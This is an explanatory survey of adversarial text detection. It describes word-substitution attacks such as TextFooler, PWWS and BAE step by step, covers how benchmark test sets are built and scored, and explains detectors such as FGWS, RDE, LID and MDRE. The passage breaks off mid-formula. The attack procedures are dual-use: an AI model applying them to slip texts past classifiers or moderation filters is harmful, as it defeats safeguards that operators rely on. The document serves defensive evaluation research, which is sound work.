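# Evaluating detectors of adversarial text

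## Adversarial texts, victim models and detectors

Adversarial text detection is the task of distinguishing texts altered to mislead a classifier from unaltered texts. A text classifier assigns labels to texts, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. Researchers have published many programs, known as attacks, that change a few words of a text until the classifier mislabels it, while keeping its meaning much the same to human readers. A detector flags incoming texts that appear to have been altered by an attack. Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which about half of the texts have been altered by attacks, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work where attacks are rare.

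The literature calls the classifier under attack the victim model. An authentic text (many papers say "clean") is one from the original dataset that no attack has changed. An attacked text is one that an attack has changed so that the victim model now mislabels it.

### What counts as an adversarial text

The idea came from image classification, where a change to the pixels can be too small for anyone to see and still alter the label. Text has no real counterpart to this. Two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out, so a definition has to spell out which differences it tolerates. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, do this with a list of constraints. Let x be the original text, x′ the changed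 one, F the victim model, and H an ideal judge who always gives the right label. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example of x if

H(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′), and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every constraint i.

The victim model has to label the original correctly and the changed version differently. Each C is a yes-or-no test that equals 1 if the pair of texts passes. Morris and colleagues sort the tests in use into four kinds: the change should preserve meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, keep enough of the original characters, and give a reader no reason to suspect tampering. In their example from Shakespeare's sonnet, changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks the first constraint. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect that someone had altered the line.

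A text that the victim model already misclassifies cannot become adversarial under this definition, because the model must label the original text correctly. The formula also does not include the correct label of x′. It assumes that the constraints keep this label the same as the original's, but human raters do not always confirm that assumption.

Morris and colleagues give a small example from a set of film reviews. The victim model is BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to many classification tasks. BERT correctly labels the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. If "film" becomes "films", BERT labels the review positive. The second version is slightly worse English, but it is still clearly negative.

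If an attack has tried everything its rules allow and the victim model still gives the correct label, the result is a failed attempt.

### The four attacks in most benchmarks

Some attacks misspell words and others paraphrase whole sentences. Detection research has dealt mostly with attacks that swap single words, partly because a spell checker removes many of the misspellings. Yoo and colleagues built their benchmark from four word-level attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler. These attacks date from 2019 and 2020, but in *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) still cite the first three as examples of state-of-the-art attacks.

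All four attacks are black-box: the attacker cannot see inside the victim model, but can send it texts and get back the predicted label and its probability. All four are also greedy. They rank the words of the text by how much each seems to matter to the prediction, then replace them one at a time in that order until the label changes.

TextFooler is the attack of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It ranks words by deletion. For each word it removes that word, queries the victim model again, and records how far the probability of the correct label has fallen. (If the deletion alone changes the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts as well.) It skips function words such as "the". Then, starting with the most important word, it proceeds as follows:

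1. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of the word in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Neighbours with a cosine similarity below 0.7 drop out.
2. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one by means of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. Candidates below a set similarity drop out too.
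4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one whose sentence is closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

On long film reviews, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. It needed about 1,100 queries per review, so an attacker who cannot query the victim model that many times could not run it unmodified.

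PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. To rank the words for replacement, PWWS multiplies two quantities. The first is the word's saliency, which is the drop in the probability of the correct label when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word, rescaled so that the saliencies add up to one over the text. The second is the drop in that probability when the word's most damaging synonym replaces it. A word with high saliency but no damaging synonym therefore ranks lower than it would by saliency alone. In one of the paper's examples, replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changes the victim model's classification of a review from positive to negative.

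The original PWWS also replaces names of people and places with other names of the same type. Yoo and colleagues generated their attacked texts with the software library TextAttack. According to its manual, *Attack Recipes API*, the library's version of PWWS leaves out name replacement because that step requires the full dataset and the true labels in advance. The version's source code imports only two constraints, against changing a word twice and against changing function words. It has no threshold for similarity of meaning.

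*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT to generate replacement words. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so the attack blanks out a word and collects BERT's 50 most likely predictions. These fit the context well but may not preserve the meaning. For example, BERT may well predict "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore applies a sentence-similarity threshold and a part-of-speech filter. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them. The two attacks differ in style. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BERT classified both as negative. BAE can also insert words, but the version in TextAttack only replaces them.

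The fourth attack, TextFooler-adjusted, uses TextFooler's search but has stricter rules for substitutions. Morris and colleagues asked people which substitutions preserved meaning, and used the answers to set similarity thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added an automatic grammar checker. These changes reduced the success rate against BERT on film reviews from 85.0% to 13.9%. The word threshold caused most of the drop, since removing it raised the rate to 87.1%.

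The table compares the four. Its last column gives the attack success rate that Yoo and colleagues measured against BERT on IMDB film reviews, which is the share of correctly labelled reviews that BERT mislabelled after the attack.

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Ranking of words | Main constraints | Success on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest neighbours among word vectors | Effect of deleting the word | Word similarity, sentence similarity, part of speech | 99% |
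| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | Saliency times effect of the best synonym | No similarity threshold | 97% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a blank | Effect of deleting the word | Sentence similarity, part of speech | 64% |
| TextFooler-adjusted | As TextFooler | As TextFooler | Stricter similarity thresholds, grammar checker | 11% |

Success also depends on the task. On news topics the same four attacks reached 81%, 57%, 14% and 5%.

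Papers use different settings for the same attack, so two papers that both claim to detect "TextFooler" may have tested their detectors on somewhat different texts. Jin and colleagues report a word threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, while both later papers list 0.5. Garg and Ramakrishnan set BAE's sentence threshold at 0.8, while Yoo and colleagues list 0.94. For TextFooler-adjusted, Morris and colleagues compared sentences with a version of BERT, but the benchmark's summary lists the Universal Sentence Encoder.

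### Flagging a text or repairing its label

Developers can respond to such attacks with a defence or a detector. A defence tries to get the victim model to label the text correctly despite the attack, often through adversarial training, in which developers add attacked texts to the model's training data. A detector scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold, without changing the label. Different detectors base the score on different signals, such as rare words, odd word choices or the victim model's internal state.

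Detection is the more modest goal, but it is enough for some uses. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a sentiment classifier over customer reviews to learn what its customers think. An attacked review comes from an adversary, so recovering its correct label would only lead the company to count the adversary's opinion as a customer's. The company is better off discarding the review. It is also better off discarding failed attacks, which distort the total even though they don't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

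Other systems must make a decision about every text. A filter for abusive posts, for example, has to allow or block each post, so flagging one only postpones the decision until a person or a more robust model checks it. A detector can still be useful there as a first stage that picks out suspicious texts for separate handling.

The two approaches also have different drawbacks. Adversarial training usually makes the classifier worse on normal inputs, according to Yoo and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also point to its computing time, and they present detection as a separate module that screens texts before they reach the victim model. But if flagged texts are discarded, every false alarm removes a real customer's text.

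### The datasets

Six public datasets recur in this research. Four consist of single texts, and Yoo and colleagues give their median lengths. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, consist of sentence pairs for natural language inference, also called textual entailment. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man plays the guitar on a stage", while "The stage is empty" contradicts it. For these two datasets, Jin and colleagues report average lengths, which are not strictly comparable with medians.

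| Dataset | Texts | Task | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | Sentiment, 2 labels | 161 (median) |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | Sentiment, 2 labels | 152 (median) |
| AG-News | News headlines with short descriptions | Topic, 4 labels | 44 (median) |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Sentiment, 2 labels | 16 (median) |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs that go back to image captions | Inference, 3 labels | 8 (average) |
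| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from speech, fiction and government reports | Inference, 3 labels | 11 (average) |

An attack on a short text changes a larger share of its words but leaves fewer altered words for a detector to find. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words in a review of average length (215 words, by Jin and colleagues' count). In a set of one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, it changed 16.7%, or three to four words.

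### Counting right and wrong flags

In this field, "positive" means "flagged as attacked", regardless of a review's sentiment. Every text in a test set falls into one of four groups, and the four outcome counts are the sizes of these groups.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked text | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Authentic text | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

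Failed attempts have no natural place in this scheme, and most experiments leave them out. The basic metrics are ratios of the four counts:

- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged texts that really were attacked.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of attacked texts that the detector flags. Another name for it is the true positive rate.
- Accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), is the share of all texts that the detector sorts correctly.
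- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of authentic texts that the detector flags.

Precision and recall are easy to confuse because both have true positives in the numerator. Yoo and colleagues report true positive rates but describe them as the share of predicted adversarial texts that are truly adversarial, which is precision. They must have computed recall, because many of their reported rates are higher than precision could be in their setup. They fixed the false positive rate at 10% and used roughly equal numbers of attacked and authentic texts, so even a detector that caught every attacked text would have a precision of only about 91%.

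## How a test set of authentic and attacked texts is built

Collections of film reviews or news items contain no attacked texts, so anyone who wants to test a detector has to produce some. Yoo and colleagues note that papers have rarely discussed how to assemble such a test set, and that the details vary from one to the next. The usual procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Take a sample of texts that the victim model did not see in training.
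2. Let the victim model label them, and set aside those it gets wrong.
3. Run an attack on the rest.
4. Keep the texts whose label the attack changed, and discard the failed attempts.
5. Add authentic texts from the same dataset.
6. Adjust the numbers until the two classes are about equal.

The attacks take a lot of computing time. TextFooler-adjusted, for example, needed up to 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDB reviews. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran their four attacks once, on four datasets and four victim models, and published the output for others to sample from. Flaws in that collection carry over to the test sets drawn from it.

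The number of attacked texts depends on the victim model's accuracy and on the attack success rate. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 SST-2 sentences and BERT as the victim model. BERT labels 92.43% of SST-2 correctly, so about 924 sentences go into the attack. With the success rates that Yoo and colleagues measured, the four attacks turn them into the following:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked texts | Failed attempts |
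|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96% | 887 | 37 |
| PWWS | 87% | 804 | 120 |
| BAE | 61% | 564 | 360 |
| TextFooler-adjusted | 5% | 46 | 878 |

The SST-2 test split has only 1,821 sentences. The victim model labelled roughly 1,700 of them correctly, and TextFooler-adjusted, with a success rate of 5%, produced only about 80 attacked texts from those. Yoo and colleagues considered this too few, so they dropped the combination of SST-2 and TextFooler-adjusted for both victim models in their detection experiments, BERT and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT with a longer training run). This left 30 of the 32 possible combinations of four datasets, four attacks and two victim models.

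This decision is reasonable, but it means the benchmark cannot measure how well Yoo and colleagues' own detector handles the strictest attack on SST-2, where it did clearly worse than on longer texts. AG-News has a milder form of the same problem, because at a success rate of 5%, its 7,600 test texts yield at most about 360 attacked ones.

### Disjoint sets and paired sets

A test set can be disjoint or paired, depending on where its authentic texts come from. For a disjoint set, the researcher draws two samples that do not overlap, attacks one, and uses the other as the authentic class. For a paired set, the researcher draws one sample, attacks it, and uses the original texts as the authentic class. Yoo and colleagues, who drew this distinction, report that an influential study of attacks on images used disjoint sets, while the earlier work on text used paired ones.

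The two designs lead to different class ratios. Let a be the victim model's accuracy and s the attack success rate. Attacking n texts then gives n·a·s attacked texts. A paired set also has n authentic texts, so the ratio of attacked to authentic texts is a·s, and the researcher cannot choose it. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, this is 0.919 × 0.99, or about 0.91, which is nearly balanced. For TextFooler-adjusted, it is 0.919 × 0.11, or about 0.10. Yoo and colleagues give the ratio in that set as around one to nine. This imbalance lowers F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) even where the detector works as well as before.

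With a disjoint set, the researcher can choose the ratio. The price is that some of the originals have to stay out of the attack. If there are N texts in all and n of them go into the attack, the classes are equal when n·a·s = N − n. Each class then has

m = N·a·s / (1 + a·s)

texts. For the 1,821 SST-2 sentences and BERT, that makes about 856 texts per class with TextFooler, 656 with BAE and 80 with TextFooler-adjusted. Yoo and colleagues also set an upper limit of 2,000 attacked texts for IMDB and AG-News and 1,000 for SST-2. They started with as many originals as it would take to reach the limit and lowered that number until the ratio was roughly even.

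Pairing each attacked text with its original in the other class gives the two classes largely the same subject matter, vocabulary and length. A detector therefore gains little by merely reacting to long reviews, for example. But the paired texts are not independent. If a review full of unusual names gets a suspicious score, its attacked version probably does too, so the standard margin of error for comparing the two classes, which assumes independent texts, doesn't hold.

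When a detector learns from examples, a random split can put an original text in the training data and its attacked version in the test data. The detector has then already seen nearly the same text with the opposite label, so its score no longer shows how it would handle new texts. Researchers can avoid this by keeping both versions on the same side of the split.

A disjoint set avoids the dependence, but its two classes are selected differently. The attacked texts come only from originals that the victim model labelled correctly and on which the attack succeeded. If attacks succeed more often on lukewarm reviews than on enthusiastic ones, the attacked class will contain more lukewarm reviews, and a detector may use that difference. Yoo and colleagues' paired sets partly share this problem, since their authentic class is the whole sample, including originals without an attacked partner, which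 would be 436 of the 1,000 in the SST-2 example with BAE.

The choice between disjoint and paired sets made little difference for the detectors that Yoo and colleagues tested on both. They report AUC, the probability that a random attacked text gets a more suspicious score than a random authentic one; guessing gives 50%. Their detector RDE, which measures how unusual a text looks in the victim model's internal representation, reached 97.7% in both designs for BERT on IMDB texts attacked with TextFooler. On SST-2 texts attacked with PWWS, it reached 86.6% on the disjoint set and 85.8% on the paired one. RDE does not learn from attacked texts, so these results may not hold for detectors that do.

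### Misclassified texts in the authentic class

Step 2 of the procedure removes misclassified texts before the attack, but they remain in the authentic class, which in both of Yoo and colleagues' designs is a plain sample of the test data. BERT's error rate on SST-2 is 7.57%, so a BERT victim model misclassifies about 76 of every 1,000 authentic sentences.

Authentic texts that the victim model misclassifies are probably harder for a detector than the rest. Many detectors look for signs of low confidence in the victim model, and a model's confidence is often low where it is wrong. At Yoo and colleagues' false positive rate of 10%, a detector raises 100 false alarms per 1,000 authentic SST-2 sentences, and misclassified sentences could account for up to three quarters of them. If the operator discards flagged texts, false alarms on misclassified sentences do less harm than others, because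 the classifier would have assigned those sentences the wrong sentiment anyway.

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) considered only texts that the victim model had classified correctly before the attack. If this rule is applied to both classes, it removes the difficult authentic texts from the test, and the same detector would probably score better. Two papers can therefore both report results on balanced disjoint sets from SST-2 but test detectors on different tasks.

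An attack's search ends as soon as the label changes, so the victim model tends to give the new label only slightly more probability than the runner-up. Yin and colleagues also measured this gap for TextFooler and for an attack that misspells words. The attacked texts that RDE caught had small gaps, while those it missed tended to have larger ones. They conclude that such detectors find texts near the victim model's decision boundary, where two labels are almost equally probable, rather than attacked texts as such.

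To remove this shortcut, they let the attacks continue until the wrong label reached a set probability, which was 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG-News, and 0.7 for SNLI. They chose these values so that the victim model would be about as confident on attacked texts as on authentic ones. RDE did much worse on the resulting texts, so the stopping rule evidently has a large effect on the score.

### The discarded failed attempts

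The filter in step 4 assumes an attacker who checks every text against the victim model and submits only the ones that fool it. Yoo and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. They argue that a real attacker will probably have no access to the victim model and that some attempts will fail, so a detector in use would also receive failed attempts.

In a preliminary test, Yoo and colleagues put the failed attempts back and had the detectors separate authentic texts from all attempts. For TextFooler and PWWS, the AUC hardly changed. These attacks fail on only 1% and 3% of IMDB texts, so there were few failed attempts to put back. For BAE and TextFooler-adjusted, which fail on 36% and 89% of IMDB texts, the AUC of RDE fell drastically.

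Even a good detector could show this drop. Yoo and colleagues point out that some failed attempts are identical or nearly identical to authentic texts, so no detector could tell them apart. TextFooler-adjusted, which has strict rules, sent the victim model only 25 queries per text on average on SST-2, against 91 for TextFooler, and used some of those to rank the words. It must often have had few permitted substitutions to try. A low detection rate in this test may therefore come from an attack that changed almost nothing, and Yoo and colleagues warn against taking it as a sign of a sophisticated attack.

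A more informative test would sort the failed attempts by the number of words changed. An attempt with eight replaced words is still a manipulated text, so missing it is a real error, but one with no replaced words is an authentic text mislabeled as attacked.

### Attacked texts that break their own constraints

The programs that build the test sets check the constraints on meaning, grammar and suspicion only automatically, if at all. Many of the texts fail these constraints when people check them.

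Morris and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of reviews and asked human judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4, "agree", as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure", and Yelp reviews had the lowest average, 3.05. TextFooler-adjusted raised the averages to between 3.94 and 4.18. One film review praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the result negative. Most readers would agree with BERT, so the victim model made no mistake, but the text still counts as a successful attack. In sentence pairs for natural language inference, even one swapped word can change the correct label.

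They also ran the texts through LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. In half of TextFooler's texts, it found more errors than in the original. Some were errors that people hardly ever make. Across 3,115 texts from TextFooler and a second attack, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural word 294 times, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 times in the originals.

In a third test, judges saw a shuffled mix of authentic and attacked sentences from film reviews and had to identify the ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for TextFooler-adjusted, compared with 50% for random guessing. So many attacked texts are not obviously odd, at least when they are short and come from informal reviews.

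*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the substitutions in the 4,140 AG-News texts, published by Yoo and colleagues, with which PWWS had fooled BERT. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. For example, "recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. PWWS puts all of these synonyms into one list, so it may try "urge" in "I highly recommend it".

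Chiang and Lee used software to determine the sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms of another sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. In one news item, the opening "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now analysed his "lineage". PWWS replaced more than six words per text on average, so few texts can have avoided a wrong-sense synonym.

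The figure of 75.4% probably overstates the damage somewhat. Software sometimes misidentifies word senses, and WordNet draws fine distinctions, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense can still read well. No human judges rated the replacements. But the other sources of replacement words look no better by the same standard. Chiang and Lee also collected the 30 nearest word-vector neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG-News texts. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms of the right sense, and about 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. Among BERT's top 30 predictions for a blank, an average of 0.08 were synonyms of the right sense.

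The attacks rely on their constraints to weed out the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three of these constraints:

- **Word similarity.** A threshold on the similarity of word vectors removes antonyms well, but it is not much better than chance at telling right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. Other forms of the same word score even higher than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours swaps such as "film" for "films".
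- **Sentence similarity.** The Universal Sentence Encoder gave about the same score whether the substitutes were synonyms or antonyms. Even with up to ten random common words in the text, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower.
- **Grammar.** In 1,039 AG-News texts that LanguageTool had passed as correct, Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then found 0.97 errors per text.

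The grammar result also casts doubt on the figures for TextFooler-adjusted. Morris and colleagues report that this attack introduces no grammatical errors, but they counted errors with LanguageTool, which the attack also uses to filter its texts. Chiang and Lee found that the attack often produces wrong verb forms that LanguageTool misses.

The human ratings differ between studies. Yin and colleagues asked paid raters much the same question and got averages of 3.96 for SST-2 and 4.11 for Yelp, close to or above the minimum that Morris and colleagues had proposed. Their averages cover 50 texts each from TextFooler, BAE and an attack that misspells words. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, so that attack may have raised the average. Their texts also came from later implementations with different settings. Many TextFooler texts don't preserve the original meaning,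 but the share depends on the dataset, the settings and the raters.

Invalid texts matter because odd texts are easier to flag. Yoo and colleagues included a simple detector, which flags texts that the language model GPT-2 predicts poorly. On AG-News, with BERT as the victim model, it reached an AUC of 91.0% against TextFooler, 73.0% against BAE and 73.3% against TextFooler-adjusted. Bad English probably explains a good part of its success against TextFooler, although TextFooler also replaces many words, about 23% in these texts. RDE scored about the same against the same three attacks, with AUCs of 96.9%, 96.9% and 97.5%. Odd wording therefore raises the scores of detectors that check the language, but it does not explain the results of all detectors.

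There are reasons to include odd texts in a test set. If real attackers run TextFooler unmodified, defenders need a detector that recognises clumsy substitutions. Some attackers also don't care whether readers notice the changes. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind. But a detector's score on these texts is a misleading forecast of how well it would catch a careful attacker, who would reread the text and pick better words.

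### Set sizes and balancing rules

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, attacked 2,000 IMDB reviews and all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. They had more authentic texts than attacked ones, so they drew a random sample of authentic texts equal in size to the attacked class, computed the detector's scores, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, balanced the classes by producing one attacked text for every original. Their detector must be trained on attacked texts, so they also needed balanced training sets, of 3,000 texts for IMDB and 2,400 for AG-News.

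| Study | Originals of the two classes | Way to balance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Disjoint in the main results, also paired | Attack fewer originals until the ratio is about even | At most 2,000 attacked texts, 1,000 on SST-2 |
| Mozes and colleagues | Paired | Average over 10,000 random draws of authentic texts | Successes from 2,000 IMDB reviews or 1,821 SST-2 sentences |
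| Mosca and colleagues | Paired | One attacked text per original | 500 texts in most tests, 446 and 480 in two |
| Yin and colleagues | Disjoint | Equal numbers | 400 to 4,000 texts, depending on the dataset |

The number of attacked texts limits how precisely a test can measure recall. If the true recall is r and the set has n independent attacked texts, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). For a recall of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with 2,000 attacked texts, 2.5 points with the 250 in a typical test by Mosca and colleagues, and 4.5 points with the 80 that TextFooler-adjusted produced on SST-2. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a test with those 80 texts could not distinguish a recall of 75% from one of 83%.

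Repeated drawing does not remove this limit. Mozes and colleagues included a weak attack that replaces random words with random synonyms. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% to 87.3%, or about 120 attacked texts out of 2,000 reviews. The 10,000 draws even out chance differences in the choice of authentic texts, but every draw contains the same 120 or so attacked texts.

Small test sets matter most when two detectors have similar scores. Mosca and colleagues compared their detector with the one by Mozes and colleagues on Yelp reviews attacked with PWWS, and found a recall of 85.3% for their own and 85.6% for the other. With 250 attacked texts, each text changes recall by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the two detectors.

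## How the main detectors score a text, and what each one needs

The detectors by Mozes and colleagues and by Mosca and colleagues caught almost the same share of the Yelp reviews attacked with PWWS, but their requirements are very different. The Mozes detector needs a list of word counts, some attacked texts for tuning, and two queries to the victim model per text. The Mosca detector needs one query for every word in the text and more than a thousand attacked texts for training. These requirements follow from how each detector works. Some detectors score the wording of a text, some score its position in the victim model's internal representation, and others score how far the model's prediction moves when a few words change.

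### Word frequency and fluency

FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), the detector by Mozes and colleagues, relies on the fact that synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS, the replaced words had an average log frequency of 6.9 in the training set (about 990 occurrences), while their substitutes averaged 4.4 (about 80). Substitutes missing from the training set explain only part of the gap, because those that do occur there still averaged 5.0 (about 150).

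FGWS undoes such swaps and checks whether the prediction changes:

1. It selects every word that occurs in the victim model's training set less often than a frequency threshold.
2. For each selected word, it collects the synonyms in WordNet and the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (six neighbours for IMDB, eight for SST-2).
3. It replaces the word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
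4. It queries the victim model with the text before and after these replacements.

Let X be the incoming text, X′ the version with frequent words, y the label that the victim model gives X, and f(X)ᵧ the probability of that label, also called the model's confidence. FGWS flags the text if

f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ,

where γ is a second threshold. In an example from the paper, PWWS had turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into one that was "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa labelled the result positive with 99.9% confidence. The confidence in "negative" therefore fell by about 56 points.

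The method can also fail in two ways. In the following invented example, the frequency threshold is 50 occurrences and γ is 0.10. The first and third texts are attacked versions of "a funny, tender film", and the second is authentic.

| Text | Victim model's label | Version with frequent words | Confidence in the same label | Drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a risible, tender film" | Negative, 0.72 | "a funny, tender film" | 0.05 | 0.67 | Flagged, correctly |
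| "an elegiac, tender film" | Positive, 0.93 | "a sad, tender film" | 0.78 | 0.15 | Flagged, a false alarm |
| "a silly, tender film" | Negative, 0.58 | No change | 0.58 | 0 | Missed |

The false alarm occurs because the authentic text contains a rare word whose common synonym suggests a different sentiment. The miss occurs because "silly" is too common for FGWS to replace. An attacker could exploit this by using only common substitutes, but Mozes and colleagues found that attacks became much less effective when each substitute had to be as frequent as the original word, because few candidates remained. BAE and TextFooler-adjusted were not designed to avoid rare words, yet FGWS does worse against them than against PWWS. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to FGWS's reliance on rare words.

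Only the scoring rule of FGWS needs no attacked data, although Zhu and colleagues class the whole method that way. Mozes and colleagues chose the frequency threshold by attacking the whole validation set with a simple synonym attack and comparing how well FGWS detected the attacked texts at different thresholds. Yoo and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each attack, using texts from that attack.

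A simpler approach is to measure how fluent a text is. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, and perplexity summarises how well it predicts a text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 predicted the text about as well as if each word were one of 50 equally likely options. The detector flags texts with high perplexity. Computing the score requires no attacked texts or queries to the victim model. But the score doesn't reflect whether a strange word affects the victim model's classification, so a badly written authentic review can score as high as an attacked one.

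The division by n matters because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added word. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022) scored texts by multiplying the word probabilities without this correction. Their fluency detector did no better than guessing, and they noted that longer texts got lower scores. Because perplexity corrects for length, their result is weak evidence about how well it works.

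### Position in the victim model's feature space

BERT turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer computes the label from that vector. Training texts with the same label tend to lie close together in the space of these vectors, called the feature space. An attack moves a text across the boundary between two labels, but often not into the region where most texts with the new label lie.

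The simplest detector of this kind fits a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, to the training texts of each class. Suppose the victim model gives a text the label c and the vector z. If the training texts of class c have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the text's log-likelihood is, apart from a constant for each class,

−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This is a distance from the centre of the class, measured relative to the spread in each direction. For a one-dimensional example, suppose positive reviews have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacked review at 0.5 that the model labels positive is 3.5 standard deviations from the centre and scores −6.1, while a review one standard deviation away scores −0.5. Papers call this detector MLE, after the maximum likelihood estimates of the mean and covariance.

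With 768 dimensions, these estimates are unreliable. Yoo and colleagues found directions in which the training vectors hardly vary at all, with variances around 10⁻¹². Dividing by such a number turns a negligible deviation into an enormous distance. A few outlying training texts can also shift the mean and inflate the spread. Their own detector, RDE (robust density estimation), deals with both problems:

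1. It takes the vectors of 8,000 training texts.
2. It reduces each vector to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the main patterns of variation in the data, including curved ones, and drops the rest.
3. For each class, it looks for the most tightly packed subset of training texts, by default just over half of them, and estimates the mean and covariance from this subset alone. Statisticians call this the minimum covariance determinant.
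4. It computes the likelihood of each incoming text under the Gaussian of its predicted class, and flags the text if the likelihood is low.

Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds. After that, scoring each text takes only one run of the victim model, which the operator has to do anyway to get the label. RDE needs the training texts and access to the victim model's internal vectors, but no attacked texts.

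Liu and colleagues tested two detectors that use distances between vectors and don't assume a bell curve. They adapted one of them, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), from work on images. It measures how the distances from a text to its k nearest neighbours grow:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹,

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. If a text has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, its LID is about 1.4. If they are at distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19, because the text has no close neighbours and all three are about equally far away. Liu and colleagues computed this number at each of BERT's 12 layers and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate attacked from authentic texts by the 12 values.

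Their other detector is MDRE, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method. For each of four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART), it measures the distance between the incoming text's vector and the nearest vector of a training text with the same predicted label. It then feeds the four distances into a logistic regression. Liu and colleagues used several models because no single one captures all differences in meaning.

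Each additional model requires another search through the training data, which for MultiNLI had 314,162 sentence pairs. On IMDB reviews attacked by swapping words, using four models instead of BERT alone raised accuracy from 75.4% to 75.6%. On reviews that the attack had paraphrased, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.1%. Both LID and MDRE need attacked texts for training, whereas RDE needs only authentic ones.

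### Reaction to small changes

Attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so removing one swapped word is often enough to restore the original label. A detector can test this without knowing which words the attack swapped. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the words to remove and how they measure the effect.

#### WDR

Mosca and colleagues test every word. Their score, word-level differential reaction (WDR), is

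WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)ᵧ − max f(x∖xᵢ)ⱼ, with the maximum over all labels j ≠ y.

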